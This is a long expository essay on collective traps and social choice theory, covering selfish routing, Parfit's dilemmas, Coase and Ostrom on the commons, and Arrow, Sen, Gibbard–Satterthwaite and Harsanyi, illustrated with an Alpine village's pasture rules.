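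In an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour. The other takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. The second road is never slower than the first, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. If half the drivers took the first road instead, they would still spend an hour, but the rest would spend only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

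Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it can't get any worse than this if delays are linear, meaning that a road with x cars takes ax + b minutes for some fixed a and b that aren't negative. This holds for any network, however large, with any number of starting points and destinations. Their proof compares the equilibrium with a version of it that has half the traffic:

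1. Take away half the cars on every route. Half the drivers remain, and each road takes at least half as long as before, so the total time is at least 1/4 of what it was. On Pigou's roads it is exactly 1/4.
2. This is the best possible way to route the remaining cars. The full cost of adding a car to a road is its own delay plus the delay it causes to others, which comes to 2ax + b. With half the traffic, this equals ax + b, the delay that drivers faced in equilibrium. They had already chosen routes so that no alternative had a smaller delay. So in the half-empty network, no alternative has a smaller full cost, and moving cars around can't help.
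3. Now put the missing cars back, on any routes at all. On average, each adds at least the full cost from the previous step, which is what a driver's trip took in equilibrium. Since these cars are half of the traffic, they add at least 1/2 of the equilibrium total.

Any way of routing all the cars therefore takes at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best possible total. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, call this near-optimality a "welcome surprise", since economists had long known that drivers don't pay for the delays they cause.

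The bound depends heavily on delays being linear. Suppose the travel time on Pigou's second road is an hour multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers on it, so that the road is fast until it is nearly full and then jams. Everyone still takes it, and the trip takes an hour. But if 21 percent of drivers took the first road, the others would get through in under 6 minutes, and the average would be about 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and higher powers raise it without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee for delays of any shape, as long as more traffic never makes a road faster: total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as many cars.

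These are worst cases, not estimates of how much time drivers in a particular city lose. The measure also adds up everyone's minutes, so a minute counts the same for a surgeon on call as for a man going to buy a newspaper.

A toll can remove the whole loss on Pigou's original roads. If the toll on the second road is worth half an hour of a driver's time, the drivers split evenly between the roads. None of them is better off from this alone, because those on the second road pay a toll worth the 30 minutes they save, and those on the first still need an hour. The whole gain is toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if someone spends it on them. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that even deliberately slowing some roads can bring the worst case below 4/3.

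### Traps without selfishness

Drivers probably don't need to be greedy or have bad motives to produce this result, since a device made of springs and strings behaves like Braess's roads. Roughgarden and Tardos describe the device, which two other researchers built. A heavy weight hangs from it, and when someone cuts a taut string in the middle, the weight rises.

In some of Parfit's examples, people act out of love. In one, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, saving his own child leaves him with one more living child than he would otherwise have. So each saves his own child, and two children survive when six could have.

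Parfit calls this an Each-We Dilemma. Each parent does the best he can for his own children, but together they do worse for the children of both. This can happen whenever a theory gives people different aims, achieving those aims depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice influences anyone else's. Poor fishermen trying to feed their families face a less extreme version. Each man's children eat slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, but all the children eat much worse if no one limits theirs. Lawyers who put their clients first and governments that put their citizens first can face the same problem.

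Parfit doesn't think that such cases refute the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests. That theory is only about what is best for each person, and each prisoner really does get a shorter sentence by confessing. He is more critical of ordinary morality, because he thinks a moral theory should at least achieve its own aims when everybody follows it successfully. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, notes that Parfit accuses only one of the theories he examines, ordinary morality, of failing in its own terms.

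A parent might answer that his duty is to look after his child himself, not to bring about the best result for her by whatever means. Parfit replies that the dilemma comes back. Suppose each of two parents can either enable himself to help his own child or enable the other parent to help theirs even more. If both choose the first, each does less for his own child than if both had chosen the second.

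He proposes a fairly modest revision, under which parents should contribute to things like preserving fish stocks when they expect enough others to do so for the scheme to benefit the contributors' own children. But he doesn't want parents who could calmly let their own child die to save three strangers' children. It is better on the whole that parents love their children, even if this leads to more deaths in rare cases.

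If both parents had wanted only to save as many children as possible, they would have saved six. But a shared aim doesn't always prevent a bad equilibrium. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine two friends, Malin and Jill, who want to have lunch together and would both prefer curry. Each expects the other to go to the pizza place, so both eat pizza. A phone call would fix this, since neither has any reason to break an agreement to meet for curry. (It is harder to arrange the call when millions of people stay on a social media platform because everyone else is there.)

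Greaves and colleagues focus mainly on a different problem, which affects people who want to do good. Wanting the world to be better and wanting to make a difference to how good it is can lead to different choices when a person dislikes risk.

Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of helping. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing a tenth of a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The risks are linked, so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one of the two succeeds. Someone who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing will choose the safe project, accepting 1.9 lives for certain over an average of 2. If both reason this way, together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved 4 lives for certain, because the only uncertainty would have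 been which of them succeeded.

The loss is small in this example, but it can be larger. If a person's utility is the square root of the lives she saves, she will choose the safe project even when it does 0.9 lives' worth of harm. Two such people would then do 2.2 lives' worth of good instead of 4.

The perfect link between the two risks is artificial. If the projects succeeded or failed independently, both might fail, and someone averse to risk for the world's sake could reasonably choose the safe project. But with many donors, the link hardly matters. If 10,000 people each took the risky project independently, they would save about 20,000 lives, almost certainly between 19,000 and 21,000. With the smaller harm of a tenth of a life each, 10,000 safe projects would do 19,000 lives' worth of good.

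Rio and Renzo both got what they wanted, because each cared about the difference he made himself, and neither would rather have gambled. They are therefore not in a collective trap, even though the outcome is worse for the people they were trying to help. Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferences like Rio's and Renzo's are not purely benevolent, but admit that the argument is not conclusive. They also consider whether people have such preferences because they want a meaningful life.

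### Bargaining and village rules

Coase's argument about bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) is one of the best-known replies. If an action harms others more than it benefits the person doing it, the others can pay that person to stop, and everyone gains.

In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbor's farm. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2, the third $3 and the fourth $4. Suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he keeps two, since a third would cost him more than it earns. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the third steer removed and up to $4 for the fourth, and the rancher will accept anything over $2.50 for each. The farmer will pay at most $2 to remove the second, so the rancher keeps it. Bargaining therefore leads to a herd of two under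 either law, and the law only determines who pays whom.

Bargaining works well for two neighbors who know each other. Coase stressed that people usually have to find the others involved, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps *transaction costs*. He thought government regulation might do better than bargaining where these costs were high, as when smoke bothers many people.

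These difficulties grow quickly in a group as large as the 4,000 drivers. All of them would gain 15 minutes from a contract to stay off the link. But a driver who refuses to sign while everyone else does can use the empty link and arrive in 40 minutes, so each has a reason to hold out. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes that reason, but it lets any one driver block the agreement. Parfit argues more generally that solving a dilemma benefits people whether or not they helped to solve it. He thinks that large groups therefore often need some people who will do their share simply because they think they should.

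The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The herdsmen in his story can add cows, but they apparently can't talk to each other or make rules. Ostrom collected cases of people who did talk and make rules, some of them for centuries.

The residents of the Swiss village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied, owned their fields privately but shared the summer pastures on the mountain. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up than he could feed through the winter. Villagers could check this easily because they counted each family's cows as the animals went up, to work out its share of the cheese. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the fine. The pastures stayed productive, and the village never divided them up or handed them over to a distant government.

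Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share, and called them design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people get is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to the users.
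- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users organize themselves.
- In large systems, local groups manage local matters within bigger organizations.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a shared pasture must end in ruin unless someone privatizes it or the state takes it over. Hardin later wrote that he should have called his subject the "unmanaged" commons. But Ostrom was looking for arrangements that had lasted, so her successes don't show how often villages sustain them. She also described failures, such as a fishery at Bodrum in Turkey where competing groups of users never agreed on common rules. Each of her cases involved at most about 15,000 people, many of whom knew each other. It is uncertain how far the principles extend to the atmosphere, which billions of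 people use and nobody can fence off.

Coase and Ostrom show that people can often get out of a trap, sometimes without much help from a government. Both replies also support Hardin's central point, because the way out is always some form of coordination. The rancher and the farmer need enforceable rights and a contract. The villagers of Törbel needed a limit on cows, a count of them, and someone who profited from catching cheats. Neither reply helps with Rio and Renzo, who would still prefer the safe project after discussing it.

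A group that coordinates must also choose which rule to adopt. Törbel's winter limit protected the grass, but it let families with more hay meadow send up more cows. An equal number of cows per family could have protected the grass just as well. Every family had reason to prefer either rule to ruined pasture, but families with large meadows would have disagreed with families with small ones about which rule was better.

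## The view that a group has no single set of wants

Suppose a mountain village like Törbel has only three families, and they need a rule for the summer pasture. They could limit each family to the cows it can feed through the winter, give every family an equal share of the places, or auction the places. The Kellers have large meadows but little cash. The Webers have small meadows, and the Freis have medium-sized ones and plenty of cash. They rank the rules like this:

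| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kellers** | winter limit | equal shares | auction |
| **Webers** | equal shares | auction | winter limit |
| **Freis** | auction | winter limit | equal shares |

The Kellers and the Freis prefer the winter limit to equal shares, so it wins by two families to one. The Kellers and the Webers prefer equal shares to an auction, but the Webers and the Freis prefer an auction to the winter limit. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle, even though each family ranks the three rules consistently. Whichever rule the village adopts, two of the three families will want to replace it with the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet published this puzzle in 1785, and economists call the pattern a *Condorcet cycle*.

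The village can still pick a winner by voting between two of the rules and then between the winner and the third, but the order of the votes decides the result. If the families start with the winter limit and equal shares, the winter limit wins and then loses to the auction. If they start with equal shares and the auction, equal shares win and then lose to the winter limit. When everyone votes honestly, the rule left out of the first vote always wins. A Weber who chairs the meeting can therefore get equal shares by holding the vote on the other two rules first.

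Cycles may be uncommon, but they would still matter. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. With very many voters, the figure rises to about 9 percent. Real voters don't rank options at random, so the true frequency could be much lower or higher, depending on what they are voting on.

### Arrow's theorem

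Condorcet's puzzle might only mean that majority voting is a bad rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is much wider. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, with five conditions on any rule that turns people's rankings into one ranking for the group:

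- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings. It can't break down because the Freis unexpectedly turn out to hate auctions.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. Majority voting fails this condition in the village.
- *Weak Pareto*: if all three families prefer equal shares to an auction, equal shares come out above the auction. A rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would fail.
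- *Nondictatorship*: there is no family whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the other two want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. If the families change their minds only about where the auction belongs, the winter limit and equal shares can't swap places.

Arrow's theorem is that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

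Many rules fail only one of them. The Borda rule, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it, fails only independence. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the families elect an official to count the cows. The Kellers rank the candidates Anna, Bruno, Clara, David. The Webers and the Freis both rank them Bruno, Anna, Clara, David. Bruno wins with 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points to Anna's 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the Kellers now move Bruno to the bottom of their list, he drops to 6 points and Anna wins, even though no family has changed its mind about whether Anna or Bruno is better.

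A common proof of the theorem uses *decisive* groups, an idea Arrow introduced (*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, 2020). A group is decisive for one option over another if the first always ranks higher when everyone in the group prefers it, whatever everyone else wants. The weak Pareto condition makes the whole village decisive over every pair of options. The proof then shows that decisive groups can always be made smaller. A larger village choosing between the same three rules can illustrate this step.

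1. Suppose some group can get the winter limit ranked above equal shares even when everyone else is opposed. Take a case in which its members rank the winter limit first, equal shares second and the auction last, while everyone else puts equal shares first. The winter limit comes out above equal shares because the group gets its way. Equal shares come out above the auction because everyone agrees on that. Since the result has to be an ordering, the winter limit is also above the auction. But the outsiders could rank the winter limit and the auction either way, and by independence only people's rankings of those two matter. So the group is decisive for the winter limit over the auction. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair.
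2. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, say the families up the hill and the families down the hill. Give the hill families the Kellers' ranking, the valley families the Webers' ranking, and everyone outside the group the Freis' ranking. The hill and valley families all prefer equal shares to the auction, and together they are decisive, so equal shares come out above the auction. If the winter limit also comes out above the auction, the hill families have got their way against everybody else, because only they prefer it. If it doesn't, it must be below equal shares, and then the valley families have got their way against everybody else. In either case a smaller group has won on one pair against universal opposition, and by step 1 it is decisive over every pair.
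3. Repeat the split until the decisive group has only one person in it. That person is a dictator, which the nondictatorship condition forbids.

The second step repeats Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of the three families. The first step relies heavily on independence, which means that if one option beats another in one convenient case, it also beats it in every case where each person ranks those two options the same way as in the first.

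### Which condition to give up

A group often does not need unrestricted domain. Suppose the families have settled on equal shares and only have to decide how many cows each may send. The Webers want three, the Freis five and the Kellers eight, and each family likes a number less the further it is from its favorite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Five beats three with the votes of the Freis and the Kellers, and beats eight with those of the Freis and the Webers. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never lead to a majority cycle, and the median voter's favorite wins. Here the median voter is the Frei family, so the winner is five.

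The original three rules don't fit this pattern. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's three options can't be lined up so that all three voters' preferences are single-peaked, because the option in the middle of the line can't be anyone's last choice, and in a cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible when people care about one feature of the options, such as their cost or how far left or right they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves a group closer to this pattern. But single-peaked preferences are no help when people are dividing something, and much of politics is about dividing things. Suppose the village has 10 francs in fines to share out, and the Kellers and the Webers vote to take 5 each. The Freis can then propose 6 for the Kellers and 4 for themselves,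 which both prefer. The Webers can respond by offering the Freis 6 and keeping 4. That leaves the Kellers with nothing, but they can win the Webers back by proposing the original split. A majority can overturn any division in this way.

Critics reject independence more often than Arrow's other conditions. Arrow defended it partly with an example in which a candidate dies after the polling, arguing that what voters thought of the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the others. In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie considers the 2000 American presidential election. We can reasonably ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when asking whether, as a group, they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. But independence also requires ignoring what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and is therefore hard to call irrelevant.

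The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* describes one ranking rule that violates independence as "not evidently unsound", though it may favor an option with broad but mild support over one that a majority strongly prefers. That could be an advantage or a fault. (The Borda rule also turns up, without anyone having voted for it, in some methods of training AI models on human judgements.)

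A more radical reply is that rankings leave out too much. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is too poor to eat, and someone proposes taking money from Peter and giving it to Paul. Paul is in favor and Peter is against. Now suppose their fortunes are reversed, and Paul wants the money for another Bugatti. Paul is still in favor and Peter is still against. A rule that used their rankings and no other facts would have to treat the two cases alike. (Independence on its own doesn't require this, because a rule can meet it and still take account of who is poor.)

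Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include cardinal utilities, where the gaps between numbers are meaningful, and found that this alone does not remove the impossibility. If the Kellers gain 2 units from some change and the Webers lose 5, the total falls. But the Kellers' numbers would describe their preferences equally well if they were all multiplied by ten, and then the total would rise. The numbers help only if a unit means the same for both families. If it does, many rules become possible, including adding up utilities, which John Harsanyi tried to justify with a theorem, and favoring whoever is worst off.

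People could also grade the options instead of ranking them, for example as good, acceptable or poor. With an odd number of voters, ranking the options by their median grades meets all five of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Late in his life Arrow accepted that grading "changes the nature of voting". But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If the Webers call a rule "good" when the Kellers would call it "acceptable", and nobody knows each family's standards, the grades give no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

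### When private choices conflict with what everyone prefers

Another of Sen's results doesn't use the independence condition, so none of these repairs helps with it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) considered what happens when people have preferences about each other's private lives. His example has one copy of a racy novel and two possible readers, whom he called Prude and Lewd.

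Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude being corrupted pleases him even more than reading the book himself would. His last choice is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

What a man reads seems to be his own business, so Prude and Lewd should each decide between reading the book himself and having nobody read it. Prude chooses nobody, and Lewd chooses to read it. So Lewd reads the book, even though both men would have preferred Prude to read it.

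Sen proved that if a rule lets at least two people each decide one private matter and also respects unanimous preferences, some combination of preferences will make these requirements contradict one another. In the example, Prude's liberty puts "nobody" above "Prude", Lewd's liberty puts "Lewd" above "nobody", and their agreement puts "Prude" above "Lewd", so the ranking forms a cycle.

This result comes closest to the claim that giving each person what they want need not make the world better. Each man gets his way on a matter that most people would say is his to decide, yet both would prefer another outcome that was available. If there were two copies of the book, so that both men could read it at once, the story could easily be a prisoner's dilemma.

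The obvious remedy is a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, and if both sign freely, it is hard to see who could complain. But each would then want to break it. Prude would rather not read the book, and somebody would have to check that he really did. Sen's concern also goes beyond bargaining. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that the Pareto principle requires Prude to read the book because the two men jointly prefer that, and Sen considers this requirement illiberal. An actual contract would give Prude a reason to read that their preferences alone don't.

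Another reply is to ignore what people want for others. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd would then not count, and neither would Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude. This removes the conflict, but it gives up the principle that whatever everybody prefers is better. It is also difficult to apply consistently. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, calls such preferences "nosy", and its examples include not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. Hardly anyone would ignore that preference. Separating nosy preferences from reasonable ones requires deciding which matters are private, and that can't be determined from either man's ranking.

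Some writers hoped that the conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle would ease if people could describe the same options differently. For example, one person might see corruption where another sees an evening with a novel. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved in 2019 that rights and the principle can still clash under this approach.

### Rules that reward misreporting

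So far every family has reported its true ranking, except perhaps the Kellers. They may have moved Bruno to the bottom of their list because they changed their minds about him, or because they noticed that Bruno would win if they ranked honestly and Anna, their favorite, would win if they ranked him last.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Their result, the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, applies to rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings, don't use chance, and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes lets somebody get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

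The pasture vote is such a situation. With a Weber in the chair, the families first choose between the auction and the winter limit, and the winner is then put against equal shares. If the Freis vote honestly for the auction, it wins the first vote but loses the second to equal shares, their last choice. If they vote instead for the winter limit, their second choice, it wins the first vote and then beats equal shares with the Kellers' help, so the chair's plan fails.

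Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, lists three ways committee members may try to manipulate a decision: changing the order of votes, misreporting their preferences, and adding or removing options. The last two can work together. The Kellers could bury Bruno only because Clara and David were on the ballot. If only Anna and Bruno were running, the lowest the Kellers could rank Bruno would be second, and he would win.

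The Webers and the Freis might anticipate this and bury Anna in return. If only one of them does, Bruno still wins, with 6 points to 5 each for Anna and Clara. If both do, Bruno and Clara tie on 6 points each, and a coin toss may elect Clara, whom every family considers worse than both Anna and Bruno. When someone raised strategic voting with Jean-Charles de Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Two medieval advocates of the same method recommended that voters swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins beforehand.

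The theorem doesn't show how large the danger is. A voter usually needs a fairly good idea of how everyone else will vote to gain from a lie, and one ballot rarely changes the result of a large election. Strategic voting is therefore probably a bigger problem in three-person committees than in national elections.

The theorem also has exceptions. If preferences are single-peaked and the village adopts the median of the numbers that the families name, lying is useless. The Kellers, who want eight cows per family, can claim to want twenty, but the median is still five. Lying is also useless if the village draws one ballot from a hat and adopts its first choice, but the winner may be an option that almost everybody else detests.

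Manipulation also counts against the easy answer to Arrow, which is to give up independence. Iain McLean, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends independence by arguing that voting rules without it suffer from "gross manipulability". But majority voting on pairs can be manipulated too, as the Freis discovered, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

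Separate votes on linked questions can also conflict. Suppose three judges must decide whether to fine a farmer for sending too many cows to the pasture. They agree that he should pay only if the limit was in force that year and he exceeded it.

| | Was the limit in force? | Did he exceed it? | Should he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge C** | No | Yes | No |
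| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority finds that the limit was in force and that the farmer exceeded it, but also that he should not pay. These answers are inconsistent, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Work on it began with discussions of how courts decide and has since produced impossibility theorems much like Arrow's.

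The same thing can happen with wants. Suppose one resident of a town wants to build a flood wall and pay for it with a tax, another wants to build it with borrowed money, and a third doesn't want it. Two of the three want the wall, but two oppose the tax and two oppose borrowing. A council that followed the majority on each question would have to build the wall with neither a tax nor borrowed money to pay for it.

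The judges can avoid the inconsistency by voting on fewer questions. If they vote only on whether the limit was in force and whether the farmer exceeded it, and derive the verdict from those answers, he pays, but if they vote only on the verdict, he doesn't. Each method is consistent, so the choice of method determines the verdict, much as the order of votes determined the pasture rule.

The judges are voting on whether the farmer exceeded the limit, a fact that doesn't depend on their votes. Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. So procedures can be compared by how likely they are to find the truth.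 If the council only wants to know what the residents want, it has no such fact to check its answer against.

### Buchanan's reply

The economist James Buchanan thought Arrow had asked the wrong question. In a 1954 article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". On this view, only individuals have wants, so nobody should be surprised when a society's decisions aren't consistent the way one person's choices are.

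Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the same argument in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. A group decision, they wrote, is the result of putting individual choices through an agreed procedure. They saw no reason to expect the results to be orderly unless one thinks of society as a kind of organism, and they did not think orderly results would necessarily be desirable.

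This is a good answer to anyone who calls the village irrational for preferring the winter limit to equal shares, equal shares to the auction, and the auction to the winter limit, because the village is not a person who could be confused. But the families still have to graze their cows under some rule. In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for wanting a consistent ranking. With one, the result doesn't depend on the path the group took to reach it. The Kellers can reasonably complain if they lost because a Weber chaired the meeting, without believing that the village has a mind of its own.

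Transitive strict preferences are enough to prevent this, even if the group's ties are not transitive. But Gibbard showed that if we relax Arrow's demand for a full ranking in this way and keep his other conditions, the only rules left create an oligarchy. This is a set of people who get whatever they all prefer, and each of them can veto any ranking that goes against their own preference. If all three families are in the oligarchy, the group ranks one pasture rule above another only if all three agree.

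Buchanan later argued that instability could be a good thing. In an essay quoted by Econlib (2013), he wrote that if majority rule settled into an equilibrium, it would permanently impose the majority's will on the people it outvoted. In the village, by contrast, whichever family does worst under this year's rule can find an ally to help replace it next year. The families benefit from this if they keep voting and nobody controls the agenda, but less so when a decision can't be undone, such as selling the pasture.

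His reply works best for matters that people can settle separately, such as what each of them eats for lunch. But someone who fully accepts the reply can't also say that letting people pursue their own wants is guaranteed to produce what they want together, because if there is no social utility, the market can't maximize it.

### Comparing imperfect rules

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of preferences. Cafe Hayek goes too far in treating this as proof that the will of the people doesn't exist, because many particular sets of preferences pose no difficulty. If all three families prefer any of the three rules to a ruined pasture, then the village wants a rule in the ordinary sense, and majority voting, the Borda rule and median grading will all rank the ruined pasture last.

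Some voting rules are still better than others, despite the theorem. Counting the conditions each rule breaks is a poor way to compare them, since dictatorship and majority voting each break only one. A dictatorship overrides everyone else whenever they disagree with the dictator, while majority voting fails only when majority preferences form a cycle. Rules also differ in how often they fail. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* notes that majority rule respects unanimous preferences and treats voters and options equally. It shows that majority rule keeps a set of such properties over a wider range of preferences than essentially any other voting rule.

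The three families fall outside that range. They could draw lots, or use each pasture rule for a year in turn, so that every family gets its first, second and last choice once every three years. Taking turns looks fair if the rules matter about equally to everyone. If the Webers lose half their income under the winter limit while the Kellers and the Freis barely notice which rule is in force, it seems much less fair, even though the three rankings are the same in both cases.

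## The view that individual wants can be added up

Whether taking turns with the pasture rules is fair depends partly on how much each family cares about them, which rankings leave out. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that strength of preference can be included. He held that anyone who judges for the whole group and accepts a few fairly modest principles must rank outcomes by adding up individual utilities.

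### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the Freis move away, and the pasture will be ruined unless the Kellers and the Webers adopt a rule. Lotteries can measure how much each family cares. The Kellers are indifferent between equal shares for certain and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of the winter limit and a 60 percent chance of ruin. If ruin counts as 0 for them and the winter limit as 100, equal shares must count as 40. The same method gives the other numbers:

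| | Kellers' utility | Webers' utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Winter limit** | 100 | 25 |
| **Equal shares** | 40 | 100 |
| **Auction** | 36 | 45 |
| **Ruined pasture** | 0 | 0 |

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms that guarantee such numbers exist. The first two are that a person's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive. The third is that mixing the same chance of another outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which of them she prefers. The fourth is that no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it would make her reject a lottery. The utility of a lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

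Harsanyi adds an impartial judge whose own preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms. The judge must also be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every family is. According to the theorem, there are then fixed weights a and b such that the judge ranks everything by

a × (Kellers' utility) + b × (Webers' utility).

The table shows why. Suppose the judge is indifferent between equal shares for certain and an 80 percent chance of the winter limit, with ruin otherwise. The unit of the judge's scale is arbitrary, so we can set ruin at 0 and the winter limit at 225, which puts equal shares at 180. Now take a lottery with a 20 percent chance of the winter limit, a 40 percent chance of equal shares and a 40 percent chance of ruin. It is worth 20 + 16 = 36 to the Kellers and 5 + 40 = 45 to the Webers. The auction is worth the same to each family, so both are indifferent between it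 and the lottery, and the judge must be too. The lottery is worth 45 + 72 = 117 to the judge, so the auction must also be worth 117.

Each of the judge's three numbers equals twice the Kellers' utility plus the Webers': 225 = 2 × 100 + 25, 180 = 2 × 40 + 100, and 117 = 2 × 36 + 45. The judge was free to decide how the first two rules compare, but that choice fixed the weights, which determine the value of the auction and of any other rule the village might invent.

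If the judge respects gains that harm nobody, he must give the Kellers a positive weight. The winter limit is worth 25 to the Webers, the same as a gamble with a 25 percent chance of equal shares and a 75 percent chance of ruin. The Kellers much prefer the winter limit to this gamble, so the judge must prefer it too.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but other writers have since given correct ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a judge who only slightly violates the Pareto condition still ranks outcomes by something close to a weighted sum.

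### How the sum avoids Arrow's result

Arrow considered rules that use only people's rankings, while Harsanyi's judge also uses the size of the gaps between options in each person's preferences, which choices between lotteries reveal. If the judge adds the numbers in the table with equal weights, equal shares beat the winter limit by 140 to 125. Now suppose the Kellers come to dislike equal shares and the auction much more, so that their numbers for these drop from 40 to 10 and from 36 to 9. Both families still rank all the options as before, but the winter limit now wins by 125 to 110. Arrow's independence condition forbids this reversal. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls imposing that condition on ethical methods of aggregation "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on the influence of logical positivism.

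Harsanyi's theorem is narrower than Arrow's in that it concerns a single set of preferences at a time, so the weights could change whenever somebody's preferences do. Sen, whom Mongin (1994) quotes, thought a proper foundation for utilitarianism needed weights that stay the same when utilities vary. Mongin set out to prove a version of the theorem that covers many sets of preferences at once.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

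The judge in the proof gave the Kellers twice the weight of the Webers, and the theorem would have allowed any other positive weights. This matters because the weights can reverse the choice:

| | Equal weights | Kellers count double |
|---|---|---|
| **Winter limit** | 125 | 225 |
| **Equal shares** | 140 | 180 |

There is a case for each column. Equal weights treat the gap between a family's worst and best outcomes as the same for everyone, which seems fair unless one family has far more at stake than the other. Suppose this gap is worth 2,000 francs a year to the Kellers and 1,000 to the Webers. A judge who counts every franc equally will double the Kellers' numbers and choose the winter limit. But if the Webers are poorer and each franc matters twice as much to them, a judge who allows for this will use the first column and choose equal shares.

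Economists commonly evaluate policies by averaging people's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that this is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone's utility gets equal weight unless the scale of each person's utility already has a meaning.

Another of Harsanyi's arguments seems to supply the weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anybody in the society, with that person's tastes as well as their position. If the observer follows expected utility theory, he will rank outcomes by average utility. But he still needs to know how a Keller's 100 compares with a Weber's 100. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that the equal weights have no meaning until something fixes the utility scales.

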